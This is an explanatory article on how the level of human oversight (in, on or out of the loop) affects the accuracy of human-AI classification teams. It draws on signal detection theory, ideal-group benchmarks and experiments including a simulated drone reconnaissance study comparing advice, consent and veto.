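# Accuracy of Human-AI Teams in Classification Tasks under Different Levels of Human Oversight

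## What it means for a human to be in, on or out of the loop

Many organisations now classify things with a person and an AI system working together. An air-defence crew sorts radar contacts into hostile and friendly, a clinic sorts mammograms into suspicious and clear, and a border officer decides whether a face matches a passport photograph. The designers of such a system have to decide how much control the person has over each case. Engineers and lawyers describe the options as having the human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop, a metaphor from control engineering. The choice affects accuracy because people and machines make different mistakes, and each arrangement lets through a different mix of them.

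When a radar contact appears near a warship, the ship's software might compare its speed, height and radio emissions with known patterns and label it hostile. The label may be wrong, since an airliner with a faulty transponder can look much the same as a hostile aircraft. The quickest way to tell whether the operator is in, on or out of the loop is to ask what happens next if the operator does nothing.

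When a human is in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person makes or approves it. If a ship's AI recommends firing and the operator is busy or undecided, the ship holds fire. When a human is on the loop, the AI's decision takes effect unless a person who is watching stops or changes it, so the ship fires if the operator does nothing. When a human is out of the loop, the AI decides the individual case and no person can intervene, so the ship fires even if the operator objects. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue of assessment criteria for AI, includes in its description of this last arrangement that the system also operates without human intervention during errors and unexpected events.

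Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish "in" from "on" the loop by modelling a weapon system that meets both targets and "noise", meaning objects that resemble targets but that nobody should shoot at. When the automation labels an object a target, an operator in the loop must authorise the engagement for it to go ahead, while an operator on the loop must intervene to abort it. Under both arrangements, the operator may also engage an object that the automation labelled as noise. The arrangements differ only in whether the system engages a labelled target when the operator does nothing.

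In this model, the two arrangements are therefore equally accurate. The operator is rational, knows how reliable the automation is and has some independent evidence of her own. A "target" label lowers the amount of evidence she needs before engaging, and a "noise" label raises it. Under either arrangement, she then presses the button or leaves it alone so that the outcome matches her judgement. If real teams score differently under authorisation than under abort, the cause must be something the model leaves out. Douer and Meyer name workload, stress, stamina, training and experience among the omitted factors.

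Inattention is the easiest of these omissions to quantify. Suppose the software labels 100 contacts hostile, 80 of them really are, and the operator fails to respond to one in ten at random. On average, that leaves eight hostile contacts and two harmless ones without a response. If the operator is in the loop, the ship engages none of the ten, and the eight hostile contacts get through. If the operator is on the loop, the ship engages all ten, including the two harmless ones. Which outcome is worse depends on how often the software's labels are right and how much harm each kind of error does.

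How quickly decisions must be made often determines the level of human oversight before accuracy is considered. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) recommends human approval for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. It recommends human supervision where human decisions may come too slowly and nobody needs to approve each one, and independent operation where regular communication with an operator is impossible.

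### Sheridan's ten levels

The three labels are a coarse version of an older scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up for remotely controlled undersea vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The scale runs from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the human altogether.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
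| 1 | Offers no assistance | No decision |
| 2 | Offers a full set of alternatives | No decision |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | No decision |
| 4 | Suggests one | No decision |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No decision |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer acts when time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action stands |
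| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The action stands, perhaps unnoticed |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to | The action stands, perhaps unnoticed |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The action stands |

The border between in and on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6, because from level 6 the AI's label takes effect without the person's approval. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), which compared several of these levels in simulated drone missions, uses three names that are handier than the numbers. Under advice (level 4), the AI suggests a label and the person enters one. Under consent (level 5), the AI sets a label that the person must confirm. Under veto, which the paper places at level 7, the AI's label stands unless the person changes it.

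Advice and consent both keep the operator in the loop, because no decision is made under either until the operator responds. But an operator receiving advice has to produce a classification, while an operator giving consent has to look for errors in one that is already filled in. Some operators are probably better at one task than the other.

Placing veto at level 7 departs from Sheridan's scale, where the word belongs to level 6 and the person has a limited time to object before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer has already acted, so a "veto" gives the operator real control only if the action can still be corrected. An operator can correct a coloured symbol on a map a minute later with little harm done, but after a missile launch the "veto" is only a notification.

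The scale has drawn criticism for decades, including from its inventor, Sheridan. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Sheridan's remark of 2000 that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected", and a 2012 US Defense Science Board report that called them unproductive as a basis for planning development. Shneiderman objects that a single scale implies that more automation means less human control. He proposes separate axes for automation and human control, citing surgical robots, where more automation gives the surgeon finer control of the incision.

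The complaint is only partly right for classification. When the operator and the software disagree about a contact, only one label can be used, so giving one more control over the label leaves the other with less. But a later refinement that Sheridan helped to write separates acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A ship can fully automate the tracking of contacts and still let an officer decide the final label, and the officer will probably judge better with the tracks.

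### When the person's role changes from case to case

Some systems don't fit a single level of oversight. Under referral, the AI decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. For example, software might label the clear-cut radar contacts and send the doubtful ones to an operator, a rule that a later experiment on radar threats tests. The operator is then in the loop for the contacts she receives and out of the loop for all the others. The label "human in the loop" would therefore describe perhaps a tenth of the system's decisions.

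Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, handle such mixtures by applying the label to a particular decision process instead of to a machine. In their example, a self-driving car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in, so the driver has three roles in one journey. With referral, the role changes even between decisions of the same kind, depending on the AI's estimate of its own uncertainty. If the software is wrong and confident about a contact, the case never reaches the person who might have caught the mistake.

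### Too much reliance, too little, and loss of awareness

An operator who can authorise or abort still has to judge when to do so, and people both act when they should not and fail to act when they should. Automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong prompt. For example, the software labels an airliner hostile and the operator authorises the engagement, although the flight schedule beside her would have explained the track. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because no prompt came. For example, the software misses a real attacker, and the operator does not look for it, although she would have noticed it on a radar screen without the software.

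Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias: a person rejects a machine's output even though it is right or more reliable than their own judgement. Experimenters measure it differently, and some overcount it by including every rejection of correct advice. The rational operator in Douer and Meyer's model has no prejudice against software, but her own evidence will sometimes mislead her into rejecting a correct label. She will also sometimes accept a wrong one, so a single error is weak evidence of either bias or aversion. Better evidence is a pattern of reliance that makes the team less accurate than it could have been, given how good each member is.

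The same person can trust automation too much at first and too little later. Hobbs and Li say that people often start by assuming automation is perfect, then quickly lose trust after any mistake. Their example is a collision-avoidance system for the F-16 fighter, which uses no machine learning and takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. They credit it with saving 13 pilots. Yet in a study of trust in such a system, one pilot expected that pilots would probably turn it off after a single mistake.

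A different problem arises when the person is willing to intervene but no longer knows what is going on. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied a navigation task partly automated by an expert system, a program built to imitate a specialist's reasoning. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness (a poor grasp of what was happening) took longer to decide. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it. The harm they reported was to decision time rather than accuracy, but if a radar operator has only twenty seconds to abort, a correct decision that comes too late has the same effect as a wrong one.

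The usual argument against moving people from approval to supervision is that operators whose only job is to override may "slack off" and discover trouble too late, as Rebensky and colleagues warn in reviewing earlier research. Designers have tried to prevent this with intermediate levels of automation, which *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) presents as a way to keep operators involved. But these levels have a drawback, since a person who must approve everything has more to do and may end up approving without looking.

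### The dispute over the words

"Out of the loop" now has two meanings. It can mean that nobody is able to intervene, or that someone who could intervene has lost track of what is happening. An inattentive supervisor is therefore on the loop in the sense of having authority, but out of it in the second sense. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the confusion to two kinds of loop: an information loop, which keeps a person informed, and a control loop, which carries instructions back to the system being controlled. They interpret Endsley and Kiris as writing mainly about the information loop.

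Wilson and colleagues' larger objection is that the kind of decisions most AI systems now support contain no loop. In a robot, sensors feed a controller, the controller drives the motors, and the sensors register the result, which closes the loop. A decision system draws on many sources and does not routinely send its decision back to them. Wilson and colleagues exempt systems that learn from human feedback as they go, but say these are far from use in consequential settings. Elsewhere they compare the phrase "human in the loop" to "greenwashing", because it reassures people without informing them. They also see a legal temptation to include a human in name only. European data-protection law gives people certain rights over decisions made solely by automated means, and the nominal presence of a human can mean those rights no longer apply.

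Baum and Laux also find the terms used inconsistently, but they keep them. They note that computer scientists use "human in the loop" both for a worker who labels training data and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They define the terms by the person's causal role instead: a person in the loop is a gate, whose contribution is needed for any decision, while a person on the loop is a switch, who can redirect a process that runs without her. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, had already suggested reversing the phrase to "AI in the loop" for the many systems in which the human is in charge and the AI assists.

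The gate and the switch are a real improvement, and they agree with the line between authorising and aborting. They do not say how much the person contributes. An operator who approves every hostile label within a second is a perfect gate and adds nothing. Douer and Meyer offer a way to measure this. Write Y for the automation's label and Z for the final outcome, engaged or not. Their measure of the human's share is

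Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where H(Z) is the entropy of the outcome, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. If the operator always follows the label, nothing remains and her share is 0. If her decisions are independent of the label, it is 1. Suppose the software labels half of all contacts hostile and the operator goes along with it 90 per cent of the time for either label. Her share is then about 0.47. At 99 per cent agreement it falls to about 0.08, although her formal authority has not changed. Douer and Meyer found the share to be often low even in systems that assign major functions to the human.

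A high share does not prove accuracy, since an operator who decided by tossing a coin would score 1. The measure shows only whether the person affects the outcome, and experiments are needed to determine whether that effect is an improvement.

An experiment is hard to interpret if its write-up says only that a human was "in the loop". That could mean an operator who chose each label before seeing the machine's, confirmed labels already filled in, or saw a tenth of the cases. Wilson and colleagues ask for a description of what people can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect, and comparisons of accuracy need at least that much. For the radar contact, the description would state whether the operator sees the raw track or only a red symbol, whether she picks the label, confirms it or may change it, and whether her abort can still stop the missile.

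## How the accuracy of a human-AI team is measured

To find out whether a person's interventions improve a classification, an experimenter needs a set of cases with known answers and a way to count the errors. For example, the set might hold 1,000 radar contacts, 100 hostile and 900 harmless. A yes/no classification has four possible outcomes: a hit (a hostile contact called hostile), a miss (a hostile contact called harmless), a false alarm (a harmless contact called hostile), and a correct rejection (a harmless contact called harmless).

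The hit rate is the share of hostile contacts that are classified as hostile, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless contacts that are classified as hostile. The two rates have to be reported together, because an operator who calls everything hostile has a perfect hit rate. Suppose an operator working alone has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Given 1,000 contacts, of which 100 are hostile, she finds 80 of the hostile ones and raises 90 false alarms, so she classifies 890 contacts correctly, or 89.0 per cent. The AI has a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It finds 90 hostile contacts and raises 45 false alarms, so it classifies 94.5 per cent of contacts correctly.

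Those percentages are less impressive than they look because the base rate, the share of cases that really are targets, is only 10 per cent. When targets are rare, correct rejections make up most of the score. A broken radar set that never reported anything hostile would miss every attacker but still be right in 90.0 per cent of cases, more often than the operator.

How far an operator can trust a warning also depends on the base rate. The AI flags 135 contacts as hostile, and 90 of those flags (two in three) are correct. If only 10 contacts in 1,000 were hostile, the same AI would produce 9 correct flags and roughly 50 false alarms, so about 15 per cent of its flags would be correct. An operator who sees mostly false warnings will probably start to treat warnings differently.

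### Sensitivity and the response criterion

A percentage of correct answers mixes together how well an observer can tell hostile contacts from harmless ones and how readily the observer calls a contact hostile. Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, separates the two. It assumes that every contact gives the observer some evidence that it is hostile. Hostile contacts give more on average, but the two groups overlap, so some airliners look more threatening than some attackers. The observer chooses a level of evidence, called the response criterion, and calls every contact above it hostile. Lowering the criterion catches more attackers but also causes more false alarms, and it leaves the overlap unchanged.

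Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how far apart the two groups are for a given observer:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the operator, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. For the AI it is 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, treat 5 as nearly perfect. The usual measure of the criterion is

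c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c indicates a bias against calling things hostile, and a negative c indicates a bias toward it. The operator's c is 0.22 and the AI's is 0.18, so they are about equally reluctant to call something hostile.

The best criterion depends on how common targets are and how much harm each kind of error does. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the supplement to an experiment on diagnostic aids, gives the most accurate criterion as c* = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′ when both kinds of error do the same harm and a share p of the cases are targets. For the operator, c* is 1.04, which is much stricter than the 0.22 she uses. Adopting it would raise her accuracy from 89.0 to 93.5 per cent without changing her ability to tell attackers from other cases, but she would let 49 of the 100 attackers through.

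A gain of four or five percentage points in accuracy can come entirely from a change in how readily people flag a case. If an experiment reports only accuracy, readers cannot tell whether a display helped people distinguish the classes or made them more reluctant to flag anything.

These measures also have limits. The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for targets and non-targets. If either assumption is false, d′ can change when only the criterion has moved. d′ is also undefined when someone makes no errors of one kind, because z(1) is infinite. Experimenters avoid this with a small correction, such as the half a case that Bartlett and McCarley added to each of the four counts.

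### What happens when two judgements make one decision

Suppose that the ship treats a contact as hostile only if both the operator and the AI call it hostile, and that their errors are independent. The AI finds 90 of the attackers and the operator also calls 80 per cent of those hostile, which leaves 72 hits and 28 misses. There are 4.5 false alarms on average, because both must make the same mistake. If the ship instead treats a contact as hostile when either of them calls it hostile, it misses only 2 attackers but has 130.5 false alarms.

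The last column of the table adds up the harm if one miss is as bad as ten false alarms.

| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms | Correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 20 | 90 | 89.0% | 290 |
| AI alone | 10 | 45 | 94.5% | 145 |
| Both must say "hostile" | 28 | 4.5 | 96.75% | 284.5 |
| Either suffices | 2 | 130.5 | 86.75% | 150.5 |

Requiring both the operator and the AI to raise an alarm gives the highest accuracy, and accepting an alarm from either gives the lowest. When errors are weighted by their seriousness, the AI alone does best, accepting either is a close second, and requiring both is barely better than using no AI. Under this weighting, requiring both is best only if a miss counts as less than 2.25 false alarms, and accepting either is best only if a miss counts as more than about 10.7. Between those values, the ship does best to use the AI alone, at least under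 rules as crude as these.

The base rate can also change how the arrangements rank. If half the contacts were hostile, the AI alone would be right in 92.5 per cent of cases, either-suffices in 91.75 per cent and both-required in 85.75 per cent. An experiment with equal numbers of targets and non-targets could therefore easily lead to the wrong recommendation for a setting where targets are rare.

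The two rules are surprisingly similar in sensitivity, with a d′ of about 3.2 when both must agree and 3.1 when either suffices. Their ten-point difference in accuracy comes almost entirely from their different criteria (1.0 and −0.5 respectively). Raising the AI's threshold could have produced much of that change without a human. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, an AI with a d′ of 2.9 would be right in 96.4 per cent of cases if its threshold were raised to the most accurate level. The team that requires both to agree is therefore 2.25 percentage points more accurate than the AI as configured, but only about a third of a point more accurate than the AI with its threshold adjusted.

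This result also depends heavily on the operator and the AI making their mistakes independently. If they shared as many mistakes as their error rates allow, for example because the same faulty transponders misled them both, requiring both would give 93.5 per cent, which is worse than the AI alone.

Some forms of oversight come close to one of these rules, though real operators follow neither exactly. An operator who reviews only the contacts that the AI has flagged, and judges each for herself, applies the both-required rule. She can remove false alarms but cannot find the 10 attackers that the AI missed.

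If she approves every flag, the team finds 90 attackers and raises 45 false alarms, exactly as the AI does alone. She is formally in the loop for every engagement, but by Douer and Meyer's measure her share in the outcome is zero. Comparing this team with the AI alone would show no difference. A careless reader might conclude that human approval does not harm accuracy, but the comparison would not have tested that.

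If a supervisor checks a random half of the flags and the unchecked flags stand, the team gets 81 hits and about 25 false alarms. It is right in 95.6 per cent of cases, halfway between the AI alone and the both-required rule. Its cost is also halfway between the two, at about 215, so by that measure the team does worse than the AI alone.

These figures assume a human on the loop. If the human were in the loop and the flags she did not reach lapsed, only 36 attackers would be caught in time and 64 would get through. Accuracy would be 93.4 per cent, which does not look very bad, but the cost would be about 642.

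### The best that a pair could do

The both-required and either-suffices rules waste information because a contact about which the AI is nearly certain counts no more than one that barely crossed its threshold. A better method would add the two observers' evidence, giving more weight to the observer who is more often right, and then compare the total with a criterion.

Sorkin and Dai (1994), in *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, worked out how well a group could perform if it did this perfectly. For two members with independent evidence, the answer has the same form as the theorem about right-angled triangles:

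d′(ideal) = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

For the operator and the AI, that is the square root of 2.1² + 2.9², or about 3.6. With the criterion set to maximise accuracy, such a team would be right in about 98 per cent of cases. If misses cost ten times as much as false alarms and the criterion were set accordingly, the team's cost would be about 67, less than half that of the AI alone.

Under this formula, the team's d′ is larger than the stronger member's, however weak the other member is. In theory, adding a person with any independent evidence therefore can't reduce sensitivity. If a real team separates targets from non-targets less well than its AI does alone, the cause is how the team combines the two judgements or how the AI affects the person's own judgement.

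The benchmark falls when the two members see the same evidence. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, gives a version for correlated judgements. For two members whose judgements have a correlation of ρ, it reduces to

d′(ideal) = √[(d′₁² + d′₂² − 2ρd′₁d′₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

If ρ is 0.5, the radar pair can reach at most about 3.0, barely more than the AI's 2.9. An experimenter who wrongly assumes independence will therefore overestimate what the pair can achieve and blame the operator for a shortfall that nobody could have avoided. An operator who has a flight schedule that the software lacks may improve the team's accuracy more than a colleague who is better at reading the radar screen but has no other information.

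Another limit applies when the AI gives only a label, without its degree of certainty. The operator's best strategy is then to adjust her criterion according to each label, as Douer and Meyer's rational operator does, which is called using a contingent criterion. In the radar example, two-thirds of the contacts that the AI flags are hostile, so she should lean towards agreeing unless her own evidence clearly contradicts the label. Only about 1.2 per cent of the contacts that it passes are hostile, so she should overrule the AI on these only if she has very strong evidence.

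Done perfectly, this gives a d′ of about 3.2 and an accuracy of 97.3 per cent. If the AI's threshold also suited the pair, the maximum d′ would be about 3.3, according to an approximation by Meyer and Kuchar that *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* reproduces.

If the same operator adjusts her two criteria to the ten-to-one cost of a miss, the total cost falls to about 99, so she can improve on the AI alone, which has a total cost of 145. The AI alone beat both fixed rules only because the rules were crude.

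### How far real pairs fall short

Bartlett and McCarley designed a task to test whether people pool evidence this well. Participants looked at images made of random blue and orange dots, on average 52 per cent one colour and 48 per cent the other, and decided which colour was dominant. The cover story was that they were sorting two strains of a fictional mineral. After practising both with and without an automated aid, each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, and learned after every image whether their answer was right.

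A computer generated the aid's evidence without using the images, drawing it at random from two overlapping normal curves with a d′ of 3. The aid's errors were therefore independent of the participant's, so the simple form of the ideal benchmark applied. The aid was right 93 per cent of the time, as stated in the instructions, and its judgement appeared before the image.

In the first experiment, which tested 40 people, the aid's judgement came with a number showing how strong its evidence was. Participants' average hit rate rose from 82 per cent without the aid to 90 per cent with it, and their false-alarm rate fell from 14 to 10 per cent. But the aid alone had a hit rate of about 93 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 7 per cent, so on average the participants would have done better to copy it.

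Bartlett and McCarley ran two more experiments, with 37 and 36 people, and pooled the results. They compared the aided scores with seven ways of combining two judgements. The table lists these from most to least efficient, with the d′ each would produce for the radar pair.

| How the pair decides | d′ for the radar pair | Real pairs' d′ compared with this method |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the evidence, weighted by sensitivity (ideal) | 3.6 | 1.00 lower |
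| Adds the evidence with equal weights | 3.6 | 0.92 lower |
| Shifts the criterion perfectly after each label | 3.2 | 0.69 lower |
| Says "target" if either does | 3.1 | 0.46 lower |
| Lets the more sensitive member decide | 2.9 | 0.29 lower |
| Follows the aid at random, as often as it is right overall | 2.9 | 0.11 lower |
| Tosses a coin when the two disagree | 2.5 | 0.27 higher |

The aid raised people's d′ by 0.54. The differences in the table imply that d′ was about 2.2 for people alone and 2.7 for people with the aid, compared with 3.0 for the aid alone and about 3.7 for ideal pooling. People's performance with the aid was closest to what they would have achieved by following it on a random 93 per cent of occasions and ignoring it on the rest. The difference of 0.11 from that strategy is small enough that it may be due to chance.

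The participants probably did not follow the aid 93 per cent of the time, because they would then have leaned much more strongly towards its answers. Two other explanations fitted the data about equally well. One, called a sluggish contingent criterion, is that people moved their criterion in the right direction after each label, but only about half as far as they should have (to −0.54 and 0.60, when the best values were −1.19 and 1.19). The other is that each person deferred to the aid in a fixed proportion of disagreements, which ranged from almost none to almost all across participants.

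The explanations differ in how informative an override is. People with a sluggish criterion overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, so their overrides carry some information. If people instead defer to the aid at a fixed rate, they override it regardless of how sure they are. Bartlett and McCarley lean towards the sluggish criterion, partly because it's hard to believe that people have no common tendency, and partly because people also adjust too little in other detection tasks.

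Participants seem to have ignored the number showing how confident the aid was, although deferring to the aid when that number was high would have helped them. The number appeared in the first and third experiments, where the aid raised participants' d′ by 0.48 and 0.58. In the second experiment the aid gave only a colour, and participants gained about as much, 0.55. Awarding points for correct answers, which was new in the third experiment, also made no clear difference.

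*No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) presented the aid's confidence as a number (a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating), in words alone, or in words with a graphic. Performance was similar in every format.

Better AI may not solve the problem, because people can use an aid less efficiently as it becomes more accurate. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2020) tested aids that were right 60, 85 or 96 per cent of the time. The two better aids improved people's discrimination and the 60 per cent aid did not. Compared with the best possible use of each aid, however, people were close to ideal with the worst one and very inefficient with the other two. The near-ideal result is less impressive than it seems, since the best thing to do with a nearly useless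 aid is to ignore it, as *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis that McCarley supervised, points out. People underused every aid to some extent, which happened to be sensible with the worst one.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) found the same pattern with 127 participants and also varied the difficulty of the task. People fell furthest short of the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they had most to gain from relying on the aid. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the shortfall with a search for targets in luggage, so it is not limited to abstract tasks.

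People can sometimes pool evidence efficiently. Sorkin studied human teams of 5 to 15 members on a graphical detection task and measured efficiency as the square of the ratio of the team's d′ to the ideal d′. Efficiency was 0.8 or more in some conditions. By the same measure, the pairs in Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 experiments reached only about 0.5.

The presence of a machine does not seem to be the whole explanation either. When Sorkin gave a single observer the estimates of 3 to 17 simulated colleagues, the observer weighted them almost ideally. Perhaps people find it easier to average several opinions than to defer to one adviser that is clearly better than they are, but these experiments did not directly compare the two situations.

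Judging dot images also differs from an experienced operator's usual work because she has no background knowledge about a random pattern, no second source to consult and little reason to care about the answer. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 videos from real colonoscopies, with and without an AI's opinion. The AI influenced them more when it was right (an odds ratio of 3.48) than when it was wrong (1.85), and doctors with the AI's opinion outperformed both the doctors alone and the AI alone. The study attributes this to doctors weighing the reliability of both opinions case by case. This is close to what the ideal benchmark requires, and the people judging dots failed to do it.

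### Three scores that a study needs

Testing whether endoscopists and an AI do better together than either does alone takes three measurements: the accuracy of the endoscopists alone, the AI alone and the team. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls the result augmentation if the team does better than the human alone, and synergy if it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. On average, the 106 experiments it reviewed showed augmentation but not synergy.

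Two tasks from an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe show how the choice of baseline can change which team looks more successful. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was 73 per cent accurate in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the team 69 per cent. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the team 90 per cent. Measured only by augmentation, the gain over unaided people, the team did better on hotel reviews (14 points against 9). Compared with the AI alone, however, the team was 4 points less accurate on hotel reviews and 17 points more accurate on birds.

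Augmentation is a very easy test to pass when the AI is the better classifier. If the radar operator and the AI settle every disagreement by tossing a coin, the team's accuracy is the average of their individual accuracies, 91.75 per cent. This beats the operator's 89.0 per cent and so counts as augmentation, even though nobody has used any judgement about whom to believe. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* similarly objects that a person can improve by always following a more accurate AI, which raises the question of why the person is there.

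There can be good reasons to use a human-AI team even when the AI alone is more accurate. The law may require a human decision, or the AI may have faults that the accuracy score does not capture. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation, the team's improvement over humans alone, as a useful measure where full automation is ruled out for legal, ethical or safety reasons. A hospital that is not allowed to let software diagnose patients by itself cannot choose the AI alone, but it can still use the AI-alone score to learn whether its doctors are discarding good advice.

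If a study leaves out the AI alone, it cannot show whether the person made the machine's decisions better or worse. For example, if a radar team scores 92 per cent, three points above the operator alone and two and a half below the software alone, the results would show only the gain. If a study leaves out the human alone, it can show that the team is less accurate than the AI, but not whether the AI's help made the operator more accurate. Either omission also makes it impossible to calculate the ideal benchmark, which requires both members' separate sensitivities.

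A team's score can be calculated from the operator's and the AI's separate scores, as in the table of misses and false alarms, but this assumes that the operator judges each contact exactly as she would without the AI. Sorkin found that people put slightly less effort into their own detection task as their human team grew larger, though not when the teammates were simulated. An operator may likewise look less carefully after seeing the AI's classification, or more carefully when it differs from her own, and only measuring the actual team will show which happens.

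The three scores must also come from comparable cases. If the operator works alone on a set with many hostile contacts and with the AI on a set with few, her accuracy will change even if the AI has no effect on her. If a study reports hit and false-alarm rates separately, rather than a single accuracy figure, readers can recalculate the result for a different base rate or a different weighting of misses and false alarms. This assumes that people would behave the same way under those conditions.

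These three scores alone do not isolate the effect of human oversight, because a study can have all three and still have tested only one arrangement, such as an operator who sees the AI's advice and enters her own label. To compare how approval and supervision affect accuracy, the experimenter has to test at least two kinds of team with the same software and the same sort of cases, and change only what the person must do for a label to take effect.

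## Drone reconnaissance: advice, consent and veto compared

Rebensky and colleagues compared levels of human oversight using simulated reconnaissance drones. Each participant carried out four missions with equally reliable drones. The missions differed mainly in what the participant had to do before a label counted.

In every mission, four drones flew themselves along routes through a desert landscape with houses and tents, photographing soldiers. The participant had to make sure each soldier appeared on the map as friendly, enemy or neutral, and then pick a route without enemies for a supply convoy. One screen showed live video from the drones, and the other showed the map and a list of photographs. The list had an "urgent" tab for photographs that still needed a decision and a "solved" tab for the rest. A mission lasted five minutes and produced about 24 photographs, so a new one arrived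 every 12 or 13 seconds on average.

In each mission, the experimenters deliberately had the drones fly past two soldiers without photographing them and, in the three conditions where the drones labelled soldiers, label two wrongly. Rebensky and colleagues put the drones' reliability at about 92 per cent for detecting soldiers and the same for classifying them, and told participants to expect roughly 90 per cent. A participant who noticed a missed soldier on the video could photograph him manually and label the picture without help.

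### What the participant had to do

In the manual condition, the drones found soldiers but did not label them. The participant opened each photograph in the urgent tab, chose a label from a menu and confirmed it. Under advice, the participant did the same work but also saw a suggestion from one of the drones, such as "Maverick thinks this is a FRIENDLY". Under consent, the message read that Maverick had *marked* the soldier as friendly, and the menu already showed that label, so the participant only had to confirm or change it.

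Under veto, the drone's label counted immediately and the photograph went to the solved tab. The participant could open it there and change the label, but did not have to look at it.

The participant was in the loop for labelling in the first three conditions and on the loop under veto. For detection, the participant was on the loop in every condition, so if a drone missed a soldier and the participant did nothing, the soldier stayed off the map.

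Forty-nine people completed the experiment, and Rebensky and colleagues analysed the results of 41. They excluded two people for limited English and six because their trust ratings or their number of hand-taken photographs were far from the average. Excluding those six is questionable, because people with unusually high or low trust in the drones are probably the ones whose accuracy depends most on the form of oversight.

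The remaining participants were 24 years old on average, and more than half had no experience with drones. They typically spent about ten minutes on training slides and videos, then flew a three-minute practice mission in the manual condition. Everyone worked under all four conditions, in an order that varied from person to person, so differences in skill and improvement with practice should have affected the conditions about equally.

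### Higher scores with less work

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.27% | 85.00% | 89.10% | 88.54% |
| Workload score | 61.17 | 60.78 | 54.04 | 52.56 |
| Distress score | 10.12 | 10.58 | 7.43 | 8.04 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants did significantly better under both consent and veto than under either manual or advice. If the conditions were equal, differences this large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. Manual and advice did not differ significantly from each other, nor did consent and veto. Workload and distress, which participants rated in standard questionnaires after each mission, followed the same pattern.

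The difference between advice and consent is the most informative in the table. In both conditions, participants saw the same kind of photograph and an equally reliable opinion, and had to confirm a label before it counted. They identified 4.1 percentage points more of the targets under consent than under advice, so better information cannot explain the gain.

Consent may have helped by saving time. Participants complained that categorising every soldier under advice was slow, and one said that the filled-in menu under consent saved "a lot of time and attention". A filled-in label may also be easier to accept, which usually helps when 22 labels in 24 are right. This would also explain why participants left more of the drones' mislabels uncorrected under consent than under advice. Both effects probably contributed.

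The wording of the messages makes it harder to separate the two. Rebensky and colleagues suspect that "thinks" made participants doubt the drone in a way that "marked" did not. Many participants also said they second-guessed themselves after a drone made a wrong suggestion. Participants rated the effectiveness of each condition from 1 to 5. Advice, which they still had to enter themselves, scored 3.3, significantly below both consent at 4.1 and the manual condition, which had no suggestions, at 3.7.

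### What the similar scores of consent and veto hide

The difference of 0.56 percentage points between consent and veto amounts to about one soldier in every seven missions. However, participants corrected the fewest mislabels under veto, and they found fewer of the soldiers that the drones had missed than under any other condition, including manual. These are reasons not to choose veto solely for its slightly lower workload.

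Participants caught fewer wrong labels under veto, even though it left them the most time to watch the video and most of them said it helped them scan and monitor the drones. Rebensky and colleagues attribute this to complacency, meaning that people stopped checking because the drones seemed to work well without help.

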